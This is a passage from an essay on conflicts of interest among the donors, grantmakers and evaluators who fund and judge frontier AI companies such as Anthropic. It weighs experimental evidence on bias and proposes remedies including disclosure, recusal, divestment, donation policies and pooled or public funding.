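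Nobody in this example gets richer if the watchdog is lenient, but the philanthropy has more to give away, so it has a charitable interest in leniency. The Institute of Medicine's definition of a conflict of interest covers this case because it doesn't require the secondary interest to be selfish.

A completely impartial philanthropist would have no good reason to want the report softened to protect the grants. If the report is accurate, the shares were overpriced, and the $50 million isn't a loss to the world, because if the philanthropy had sold the shares the day before, the buyer would have lost the money instead. But most people think their own projects are more valuable than whatever a stranger would have done with the money, and philanthropists probably think so more than most. They may also find a charitable loss harder to ignore than a private one, since it is respectable to worry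 about grants that will never happen.

### Drug companies and the trials they pay for

The best-known evidence on funding and research findings comes from medicine. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that they combined 75 studies comparing industry-funded trials with others, covering more than 8,000 trials, and reached much the same conclusions as earlier reviews. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes the previous version, which covered 48 papers. In that version, industry-sponsored studies were more likely than others to report that a drug or device worked and to conclude that it was beneficial.

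More recent figures show a similar pattern even among trials that all had some industry money. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of 303 trials (92%) funded by industry alone, and in 85 of 106 trials (80%) funded jointly by industry and others.

The gap can come from sponsors' choices even when researchers are unbiased and report their results honestly. A company may pay the full cost of a trial only when it already expects the drug to succeed, or it may choose a weak treatment for comparison. A grantmaker can also tilt the evidence on AI safety in its own favour by choosing which questions to fund.

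These studies can't test the donors' defence, however, because drug companies keep their profits.

### Auditors and hired advisers

Experiments on professional judgement come closer, because some separate being on someone's side from being paid to help that side. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four firms five hypothetical accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. The researchers told half that the company in question had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor.

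Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. This difference appeared even though the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and the auditors had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. The article also compares the auditors' own valuations, but the test statistic and *p*-value for that comparison don't match, so it is safer to ignore that result.

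In a second experiment, the researchers put 112 people into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and one adviser per side. The buyer and seller negotiated the sale of a fictional company. Some advisers earned more if their client got a better price, some hoped for future business from the client, and some received a flat $9. Each adviser then gave the researchers a private valuation and earned a bonus if it was close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million.

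The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. How the advisers were paid made no significant difference. Those on the flat fee had nothing to gain from favouring their client and could earn more by being accurate, yet they leaned towards the client. The experiment suggests that bias can arise without personal profit, though with only 56 advisers across the three payment schemes, it could have missed a moderate effect of pay.

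The advisers also underestimated how much their roles biased them. The sellers' advisers thought their role had raised their valuations by $0.89 million, and the buyers' advisers thought theirs had lowered them by $0.13 million. Together, these estimates account for about $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this process "moral seduction", in which professionals often don't notice how far a conflict has compromised them.

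Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues found a similar bias in bargaining experiments in the 1990s. They gave pairs of people the same file from a lawsuit, assigned one person to each side and asked both to predict the judge's award. People tended to predict awards that favoured their own side. Pairs settled more often if they learned their sides only after reading the file, which suggests that the bias enters while people read the evidence.

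These findings give some support to the Anthropic employee who told Carlsmith that his equity affected his judgement much less than his colleagues' opinions did. But they also suggest that he isn't in a good position to know.

### When the gain goes to someone else

Other researchers have tested directly whether people behave better when they don't keep the money. In *Cheating more when the spoils are split*, Wiltermuth (2011) asked 262 people to unscramble nine words in order and report how many they had solved. They earned money only for the words they solved before their first miss. The third word could only be "taguan", an obscure name for a flying squirrel. None of 30 people had solved it in an earlier test, so anyone who claimed to have solved it was probably cheating.

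When participants kept the full $2 per word, 22% claimed to have solved it. When they got $1 and a stranger got $1, 37% did, and when the other dollar went to a friend, 43% did. When a stranger got the full $2, 16% did. Participants said they would rather have an extra dollar themselves than give it to a friend, so the friend's gain can't have been their main reason for cheating. Wiltermuth thinks sharing the money gave them an excuse. If he is right, people cheat most when they gain something themselves and can use someone else's gain as an excuse.

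Chua, Chang and Riambau (2022) studied a situation closer to the donors' in *Lying behavior when payoffs are shared with charity*. They asked 524 people in Singapore to roll a die in private and report the number, and paid out more for higher numbers. Each participant kept all, some or none of the money, and the rest went to a charity they had chosen from a list of five.

The researchers could estimate how many people had lied, but not which ones. They assumed that only people who rolled a 1, 2, 3 or 4 had a reason to lie. An honest group would report those numbers about 66.7% of the time. The group that gave everything to charity reported them 59.8% of the time, about 10% less often than expected, so roughly one in ten people with a reason to lie did so.

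| Share of the money the participant kept | Estimated share who lied, among those with a reason to | Share of all participants who later admitted lying |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 21% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 25% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 29% | 7.8% |
| 0% | 10% | 2.9% |

Giving away 90% of the money made no apparent difference to how often people lied, but giving away all of it seems to have made a large difference. The lying rate for the group that kept nothing is a rough estimate because the group had only 102 people, and the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 25%.

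In *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, Mokos, Fedor and colleagues (2026) tested how adding a charitable donation to people's own winnings affects their honesty. Participants believed they were playing with a partner at another university, but the partner was a computer program. The partner reported a die roll first, and both players could win money only if the participant then reported the same number. For half of the participants, a win also sent a small donation to charity at no cost to them.

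Honest players would match about 3.3 times in 20 rounds. When the partner seemed to be cheating, participants matched an average of about 5.7 times if charity benefited and 4.3 times if it didn't. When the partner seemed honest, the averages were about 5.3 and 4.0, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Each of the four conditions had only 36 people, and the sums were small.

The evidence is mixed on whether people behave better when charity gets everything. In a 2017 experiment by Lupoli and others, cited by Chua and colleagues, people lied about as much for charity as for themselves. A 2012 British experiment by Lewis and others seemed to show that charity encourages lying. But as Mokos and colleagues note, it had no control group, so Lewis and others had to compare their participants with people in someone else's experiment. The British participants reported rolls very close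 to those of the Singapore group that kept nothing, which had the lowest estimated rate of lying.

Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Chua and colleagues point out that Wiltermuth's participants had to work at a puzzle, whereas rolling a die takes no skill. People who have put in effort may find it easier to feel that they, or the people they share with, deserve the money.

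### Retractions and disputed data

Anyone using this research should be careful, because several well-known papers on dishonesty have had serious problems. In 2021 a leading journal withdrew a paper claiming that people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. *Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (2021) cites evidence from three outside researchers that called the data into question. Max Bazerman, who worked on the auditor study, co-wrote the withdrawn paper with Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and others. The retraction doesn't show that anything is wrong with the auditor study, which used different data.

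Ariely has since had a second paper, on procrastination, retracted (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted after sleuths find signs of data tampering*). Gino and Ariely also wrote a much-cited 2013 paper with Shahar Ayal on cheating that benefits other people. It doesn't appear to have been retracted. Many Co-Authors, a project that records where the data in Gino's papers came from, has a page on it (*Living #90*). Until its data are better established, the paper shouldn't be given much weight either way.

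Neither Gino nor Ariely is an author of the experiments with auditors, advisers, word puzzles and dice described earlier. But Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, criticises the quality of this literature in general. Averaging many studies doesn't solve the problem. Joe, Leif and Uri (2023), in *Meaningless Means #3* on the research blog Data Colada, argue that a large meta-analysis of dishonesty experiments combined results too different to average, even among studies that all used a private coin flip.

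The two more recent experiments deserve somewhat more trust because Chua and colleagues published their data and code, and Mokos and colleagues registered their main tests in advance and published their data. Wiltermuth's finding about sharing with a stranger is weaker because it barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = .05).

### What this means for particular donors

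If the Singapore result holds more generally, it matters whether a donor gives away all of a stake or only most of it. Moskovitz is closest to the group that kept nothing, assuming he and Tuna transferred their whole stake. But the participants in Singapore picked a charity from a list a few minutes before rolling the die. A donor who has spent years building a foundation cares much more about what it can afford, and may still help decide how it spends the money.

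Anthropic's founders are more like the groups in the experiment that kept part of the payoff. At the offer price, the 20% that Daniela Amodei hasn't pledged would be worth about $4 billion. The experiment gives little reason to think that pledging 80% removes 80% of the bias. Tallinn still owns his shares personally, so he could keep some of the proceeds if he changed his mind.

Anthropic's matching scheme looks a bit like the game with the free donation. An employee who pledges shares can direct the company's matching shares to a cause while keeping the rest of their own stock. A higher share price increases both the employee's wealth and the value of their gift, so they have a private reason to want Anthropic to succeed and a charitable reason they can cite.

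These comparisons are loose. The experimenters measured lies that participants told for a few dollars about facts they knew. A donor with billions at stake is more likely to misjudge a hard question than to lie about a known fact. The auditors' problems had no clear answer and required judgement, which makes them more like an AI evaluation.

### The longer chain from donor to evaluator

The size of the effect in drug trials isn't a good estimate of its size in AI safety, because safety donors are usually less involved in the research they fund. A drug company pays for a trial directly and often helps to run it. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 329 of the 409 industry-sponsored trials had at least one author who worked in industry. A safety donor usually gives to a grantmaker, whose staff choose a group to fund, and that group's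 researchers then write about a company. The donor may never see a draft, and the grantmaker's staff and the researchers may not own any shares.

A salaried grantmaker is in a similar position to the advisers who earned a flat $9. Both work for someone with an interest in the outcome but don't gain directly from it themselves. The advisers were still biased, but their clients had made clear in writing what valuation they wanted. There is no public evidence that Moskovitz has asked Coefficient's staff to treat Anthropic leniently. The staff do know that he invested in the company, but that is a much weaker signal of what he wants.

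Distance might also reduce bias. In a third experiment, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman varied how well the advisers knew their clients. Advisers who never met their client favoured the client by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the others. The difference could have been due to chance (*p* = .11), so it offers only slight support for the idea that distance weakens bias. People in AI safety also often know each other socially, which makes them closer than their formal ties suggest.

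The length of the chain matters less if bias enters at the start, when a grantmaker chooses whom to fund. The evidence from AI safety groups themselves is too limited to show whether this happens.

### Reputation and fear of AI

Donors also have reasons to want harsh reports. Moskovitz and Tallinn have spent years building reputations for taking AI risk seriously. They would lose a great deal if someone showed that they had protected a company they had invested in, and the evaluators would be risking their reputations too.

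Reputation works best when outsiders can check the result, as they often can with a benchmark. But they usually can't see why a grantmaker turned someone down or a researcher dropped a project.

A charitable purpose may also weaken this restraint. In the Singapore experiment, one of the 108 people who kept all the money admitted to lying, which was about 4% of the estimated liars in that group. Among those who gave some or all of it to charity, between 22% and 29% of the estimated liars admitted it. These percentages are based on just 23 confessions, but they fit the idea that people feel less ashamed of a lie that helps a good cause. A funder that had protected a share price for the sake of its grants might likewise feel it had little to hide.

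Fear of AI should be a stronger restraint. The philanthropy that loses $50 million because of a critical report might be willing to spend $1 trillion to prevent an AI catastrophe. In that case, burying the report would be a mistake by its own values if doing so raised the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 20,000. A donor who believes that AI could kill everyone should therefore want to know about a dangerous flaw, even at a high cost to the endowment.

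But many of these donors also believe that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. If a report helps a more reckless company overtake Anthropic, such a donor could see it as both dangerous and expensive. The belief and the money then both give the donor a motive to doubt the report, and the donor can't easily tell which one is responsible. So fear of AI should do more to offset financial bias when donors judge research into dangers that all the companies share than when they judge research that compares Anthropic with OpenAI.

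## Disclosure, recusal and divestment as remedies

Donors and grantmakers can disclose a conflict of interest, recuse themselves from the decisions it affects, or give up the shares. Donors who only promise to give away the proceeds from their shares still have an interest in the share price. Evaluators can refuse some kinds of money or look for funders with no stake in AI companies. Most current rules cover employees and company money, but not the investors who fund much of the AI safety field.

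### Disclosure inside a grantmaker

Open Philanthropy's staff disclosed their conflicts of interest mainly to each other. Under the policy summarised on its website, each grant investigator (the employee who examines a proposed grant) kept a list of relationships and financial interests that might create a conflict. The list covered relatives, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and anyone who supported the investigator financially. Investigators had to update it at least once a year.

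The legal team then decided which conflicts needed action. The mildest step was to tell the other people approving the grant about the conflict. For more serious conflicts, an independent reviewer assessed the grant or the investigator stepped aside completely. The choice depended partly on whether anyone suitable could take over. Staff couldn't trade shares in companies on a restricted list, and failing to report a conflict could count as poor performance.

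This is a sensible way to handle an investigator whose husband runs a grantee, but the policy covered "team members", and the largest known financial interest in Anthropic belonged to the main donors. An investigator assessing Epoch AI would have had to disclose a close friend on its staff, but not Moskovitz's investment in a company whose models Epoch tests. Colleagues presumably knew about the investment, but readers of Epoch's scores might not have. Open Philanthropy had mostly stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees in 2017.

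Even careful publications can overlook funding ties they need to disclose. Transformer disclosed two of its own in its article on Anthropic's donors, but disclosed a third, money from Longview, only after publication.

The law doesn't require donor-advised funds to disclose their donors' names publicly, or Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund to disclose its grants.

A list of donors also doesn't show how much an organization depends on each one. Readers would learn far more from "An investor in Anthropic paid for 40% of our work last year" than from seeing the investor's name among thirty others.

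### Whether disclosure reduces bias

Disclosure can make advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) with an experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in jars. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance, while advisers examined it up close and suggested a figure. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more if the guess was accurate, but others earned more if it was high. The researchers told only some guessers about the incentive for high guesses.

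Advisers suggested about $16 on average when they had no conflict, about $20 when they had a hidden conflict, and about $24 when the guessers knew about the conflict. The guessers' own estimates averaged roughly $14, $17 and $18, respectively. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3, but their advisers had raised it by $4, so disclosure left the guessers worse off.

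Advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected people to apply to their advice, or felt that it was acceptable to mislead people who had been warned. The same three researchers found a similar pattern in 2011 when people estimated house prices. Other results differ. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters summed up theirs in the title of a 2013 article, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found in 2009 that disclosure worked better when the people receiving advice could penalise a biased adviser. In a 2014 study by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who would have to disclose any conflict of interest often avoided having one when they could.

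These experiments suggest that readers are bad at correcting for a conflict of interest. They don't show that disclosure would make SaferAI or METR more lenient, because an AI evaluator isn't much like an adviser who earns more for a higher guess. Disclosure is more useful to those who can act on it, such as a government agency that can hire a different evaluator. Having to disclose gifts may also lead a group to turn down one that it would be embarrassed to announce.

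### Recusal when the donor has the conflict

Recusal works well if someone else can do the job. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* gives the example of a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company. That reporter can't cover the company directly, so a colleague does it. Karnofsky went further and gave up grantmaking altogether, partly because of his marriage.

A main donor is harder to replace, which limits what recusal can do. Moskovitz and Tuna could leave the room whenever Coefficient's directors discussed Epoch AI, but the people who stayed would still know whose money they were spending and who could reduce next year's budget. A stronger form of recusal would give a separate committee a fixed sum for several years to spend on evaluators as it chose, and the donor could not take the money back. The donor's displeasure would then matter only when the budget came up for renewal.

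Donors also can't easily recuse themselves from one company. SaferAI, for example, rates Anthropic and its rivals in the same exercise with the same staff, so Tallinn can't pay for OpenAI's score and leave Anthropic's to another donor.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's use of several recommenders helps more, because one enthusiastic recommender can be enough to get a group funded. Suppose each of six recommenders has a 20% chance of strongly backing a group that criticises Anthropic. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. If all six think alike, it is still 20%. The benefit therefore depends on choosing recommenders who disagree. Tallinn still makes the final decision, but if the fund published the sums its recommenders proposed beside the sums he approved, outsiders could check whether he had reduced grants to Anthropic's critics.

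Donors could instead let an outside grantmaker decide, but there aren't many. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites a review that found only a few dozen people making AI safety grants worldwide, many of them junior. In such a small field, the independent reviewer may be a friend or former colleague of the person recused.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that his organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. That may be true of Berger and his staff, but Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives. If they join its funds, more of its donors will have a conflict of interest that its staff policy doesn't cover.

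### Three questions about giving up shares

Donors can divest in several ways, with very different effects on who gains if the share price rises, who votes the shares, and who chooses the grants.

| Arrangement | Who gains if the price rises | Who votes the shares | Who chooses the grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor keeps the shares, as Tallinn has | The donor, and whatever the donor later funds | The donor | The donor, perhaps with advice |
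| Donor sells the shares and gives cash | The buyer | The buyer | The donor |
| Donor gives the shares to a nonprofit that the donor controls | The nonprofit and its future grantees | The donor, through the nonprofit | The donor, through the nonprofit |
| Donor gives the shares to an independent nonprofit | The nonprofit and its future grantees | The nonprofit's directors | The nonprofit's directors |
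| Donor puts the shares in a blind trust | The donor, until the trustee sells | The trustee | The donor |

Only a sale ends the financial interest completely, but it can be expensive, as the FTX estate's early sale of its Anthropic shares showed. American tax law also discourages donors from selling shares before they give. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* explains that founders who donate shares can deduct the full market value from their income and never pay tax on the gain. Some members of Congress object to the lost revenue.

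A founder who sold $10 million of shares that had cost almost nothing would owe up to about $2.4 million in federal tax, which could leave about $7.6 million for charity. If she instead gave the shares to a charity that sold them the next day, the charity would have almost the full $10 million. The cheapest way to end the conflict of interest is therefore to give the shares away on condition that the recipient sells them promptly.

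After Anthropic's IPO, restrictions on selling shares delay divestment. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. They must keep most of the rest until spring 2027.

In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages the assets and doesn't tell the owner what they are. This works for a mixture of investments that the trustee can gradually replace, but it does little for a donor who puts in only Anthropic shares, because the donor knows what the trust owns until the trustee sells. For this reason, under American ethics rules, a public official still has an interest in each original asset until the trustee has sold nearly all of it.

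Selling voting shares also gives the votes to a stranger. Anthropic's founders already control most general shareholder votes, but NPR reports that dissolving the Long-Term Benefit Trust would take the approval of all seven founders and a separate majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. A donor who wants the trust to survive therefore has some reason to keep voting shares, or to give them to a nonprofit that would vote to keep it.

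### The Moskovitz and Tuna transfer

Moskovitz and Tuna very likely transferred their whole stake to a nonprofit. If so, they no longer gain personally when Anthropic's share price rises, but the nonprofit does. The price fell by 24% between the close on the first day of trading and the low on 25 November. Based on outside estimates of the holding, that fall would have reduced its value by between $1.1 billion and $3.4 billion.

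Outsiders don't know who votes the shares or who will choose the grants, because the couple haven't named the nonprofit. If the couple control it, they have given up their personal profit but still vote the shares and choose the grants. If independent directors run it, the couple have given up that control too. If those directors have already sold the shares, most of the conflict is gone.

The couple could resolve most of these concerns by naming the nonprofit and its directors and publishing a timetable for selling the shares. For example, the nonprofit could sell an eighth of its original holding every three months. It would then sell all its shares within two years, and nobody would have to decide whether to sell just before or just after a harsh report. If the stake is above 0.5% of Anthropic, the restrictions on large shareholders might delay the first sale until November 2027.

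The OpenAI Foundation does worse on all three questions, because it keeps the gains, the control over the company and the choice of grants.

### Ford and Wellcome

In the early 1950s the Ford Foundation owned almost nine-tenths of the shares in Ford Motor Company, but those shares had no votes, and the Ford family controlled the company. In 1956 the foundation sold about 10 million shares to the public for more than $600 million, and it kept selling until it had none left in 1974.

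The foundation's shares gained voting rights when the public bought them. Anthropic matches its employees' gifts with Class N shares, which generally also gain voting rights when sold, so a charity that sells them adds to the number of outside voters.

The Wellcome Trust in Britain is the closer precedent, because it paid for medical research while it owned a drug company. Henry Wellcome left all the shares in his business to the trust when he died in 1936. The trust sold about a quarter of the company in 1986, reduced its holding to around 40% in 1992, and agreed to sell the rest to Glaxo in 1995.

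Both foundations became richer and less dependent on one company, and neither had to stop funding work in its field. But Ford took almost two decades to sell its shares, and Wellcome held its shares for fifty years before spending another nine selling them. A donor who thinks powerful AI could arrive within a few years can't wait that long, though selling 1% of a listed company is much easier than selling most of one.

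### What American law requires

US law forces some foundations to sell shares, but it was designed to limit their control of companies. A 1969 law generally bars a private foundation and its insiders, such as its main donors and their families, from together owning more than 20% of a company's voting shares. A foundation that receives too many shares as a gift normally has five years to sell the excess. Congress extended these limits to donor-advised funds in 2006.

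A foundation may keep up to 2% of a company however much its insiders own. The highest estimate of Moskovitz's former stake is 0.8%, so no foundation would have to sell it. Each Anthropic founder has pledged shares worth about 1.1% of the company, so the seven founders could each give to a separate foundation without any of the foundations having to sell. If they all gave their shares to one foundation, it would own about 8% and would probably have to sell down to 2%, because the founders also control so many votes.

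The limits don't apply to a company's own LLC, such as the Public Benefit Fund. They also don't generally apply to public charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its tax returns as one. If the OpenAI Foundation were a private foundation, its 26% stake would be well over the limit.

None of these rules restricts whom a foundation can fund. A foundation with a 1.9% stake in Anthropic, worth about $28 billion at the listing valuation, could legally fund every group that evaluates the company.

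### Which donations evaluators refuse

Evaluators can also act on their own by refusing donations. METR now refuses those "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies, a stricter rule than its earlier ones. Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026, METR described a policy that barred donations from executives but not from all employees. The wider ban appeared on *METR*, the group's fundraising page at every.org, by May, months before Anthropic's listing, and was still in force after the listing.

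The words "at the direction of" also cover an employee who recommends a grant from a donor-advised fund. METR's *Why donate?* explains that every.org passes donations on in batches, which makes the rule harder to enforce, so METR probably relies partly on donors to read and obey it. The rule doesn't mention former employees, who may leave Anthropic with millions of dollars of its stock.

METR's funding rule doesn't mention investors, and METR accepts money from several funders with ties to investors in AI companies. It thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, and Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, who took part in Anthropic's Series A. It also thanks people from Jane Street, which bought $100 million of Anthropic shares from the FTX estate. None of this breaks METR's rule, and METR has so many donors that it could probably afford to lose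 any one of these. But being independent of AI companies doesn't make METR independent of people who profit from them.

METR also uses large amounts of free tokens from the companies, the units in which they bill for using their models, and doesn't count them as funding. Free tokens are still a kind of support, because an evaluator that had to buy them would need a bigger budget. But a company gains little by giving them to a group that won't publish what the company wants.

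The Tarbell Center, which publishes Transformer, has a similar rule, and it too leaves room for investors.

Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, including Google, and has contracts with some of them, though most of its funding comes from grants and donations. Its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of difficult mathematics problems, shows how such funding can go wrong. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems. Epoch revealed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from telling people sooner, and accepted that it should have negotiated for more openness.

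SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons, tries to avoid conflicts of interest without refusing all money from AI companies. It sometimes charges companies enough to cover the cost of a test. It discloses in every public report whether it was paid, and never accepts payment that depends on the result. Companies can see a report before publication and ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. These rules build on AEF-1, a standard that SecureBio, METR and other evaluators wrote together.

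Groups that had no published policy on gifts from employees in March 2026, such as the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, may well refuse them in practice, but a rule is much easier to adopt before someone offers $5 million than afterwards.

### What "no financial interest" should mean

In its 2026 scaling policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, the same condition it sets for the Long-Term Benefit Trust's trustees. The rule is simple to apply to a few trustees but harder to apply to an organisation with fifty staff, a dozen funders and a pension plan.

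*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes more detailed rules. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in a company they audit. Other team members could if they disclosed them, because excluding every expert with AI shares might leave too few auditors. The paper also proposes a public register of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

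Before Anthropic's listing, former employees had trouble selling their shares at short notice, which was a good argument for exceptions to these rules. Once the restrictions on selling end, an auditor who holds shares can sell them in an afternoon. The listing also lets index funds buy Anthropic stock, so many people may soon own a tiny part of the company through their retirement savings. Brundage and colleagues treat such indirect holdings separately, and it would be absurd to disqualify a reviewer because her pension contains $200 of Anthropic stock.

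Neither approach clearly covers donations from people who own shares, but Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting how much an auditor earns from any one client. The benchmark in other industries is usually 10% or 15% of annual fees, though they think it might have to be higher in AI because there are so few clients. An evaluator could apply the same limit to the combined donations from everyone who owns Anthropic shares. With a $20 million budget, it could then take $2 million or $3 million from them, compared with almost $10 million under METR's old limit of half its funding.

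### Pooled and public money

Evaluators could avoid many of these problems if someone other than a donor or a single company paid them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which the paper estimates at $10 million to $50 million a year. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators and regularly rotate them among companies.

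A pooled fund would greatly weaken any one company's influence over its evaluator. If ten companies paid equal amounts and one left in protest, the fund would lose 10% of its money, whereas an evaluator with a single client would lose everything. But the companies would still share an interest in mild evaluations, and they could all threaten to stop paying. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but it would need a law.

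An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives the idea some support. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to assign some auditors at random, pay them from a central pool and recheck part of their work. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), they reported that these auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that exceeded the pollution limit. The factories also cut their pollution. Because the regulator changed several things at once, the central pool may not explain all of the improvement.

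Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers, regulators or businesses that use AI. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But there is little evidence about how these methods would work in AI, and Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one of them. They call for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

The people making these proposals have interests too. When they wrote their plan, Koivula was a fellow at the Future of Life Institute and Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, an organization that a pooled fund might pay. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Epoch AI and SaferAI. They disclosed where they worked, and evaluators are bound to be among the people who understand AI evaluation best.

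Governments already pay for some of this work. Brundage and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart has much less. The institute also funds METR, which earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. Public money has no connection to Anthropic's share price, but a new government can cut it, and ministers who want AI companies to invest in their country may not welcome a harsh report. Berger told Smith that government institutes have also struggled to keep staff, which is one reason he thinks philanthropy should pay for evaluators until governments are ready to regulate.

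A publicly funded evaluator would still depend on AI companies for access to their unreleased models. Only a legal right to test the models would end that dependence, and it would protect evaluators regardless of who funded them.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Risk it addresses | Risk it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers don't know about a conflict | Readers can't tell how much to correct for it | Low, apart from some loss of privacy |
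| Recusal by staff | An employee favours a friend, relative or holding of their own | The main donor's interest | Slower decisions, and few replacements |
| Several recommenders | One person's bias decides a grant | Recommenders may think alike, and the donor can overrule them | More staff time |
| Sale of shares | The donor gains from a higher price | Friendships, reputation and shared beliefs | Tax, lost gains and lost votes |
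| Transfer to a nonprofit | The donor profits personally | The nonprofit still gains, and the donor may control it | The donor gives up the money for good |
| Blind trust | The donor times sales or directs votes | The donor knows what is in it until the trustee sells | Fees and loss of control |
| Refusal of company and employee money | Evaluators depend on the companies they judge | Investors' money, free tokens and need for access | Smaller budgets |
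| Pooled company funding | One company can punish its evaluator | The industry's shared interest in mild evaluations | A new institution, and probably a law |
| Public funding | Evaluators depend on AI share prices | Political pressure, budget cuts and need for access | Taxpayers' money |
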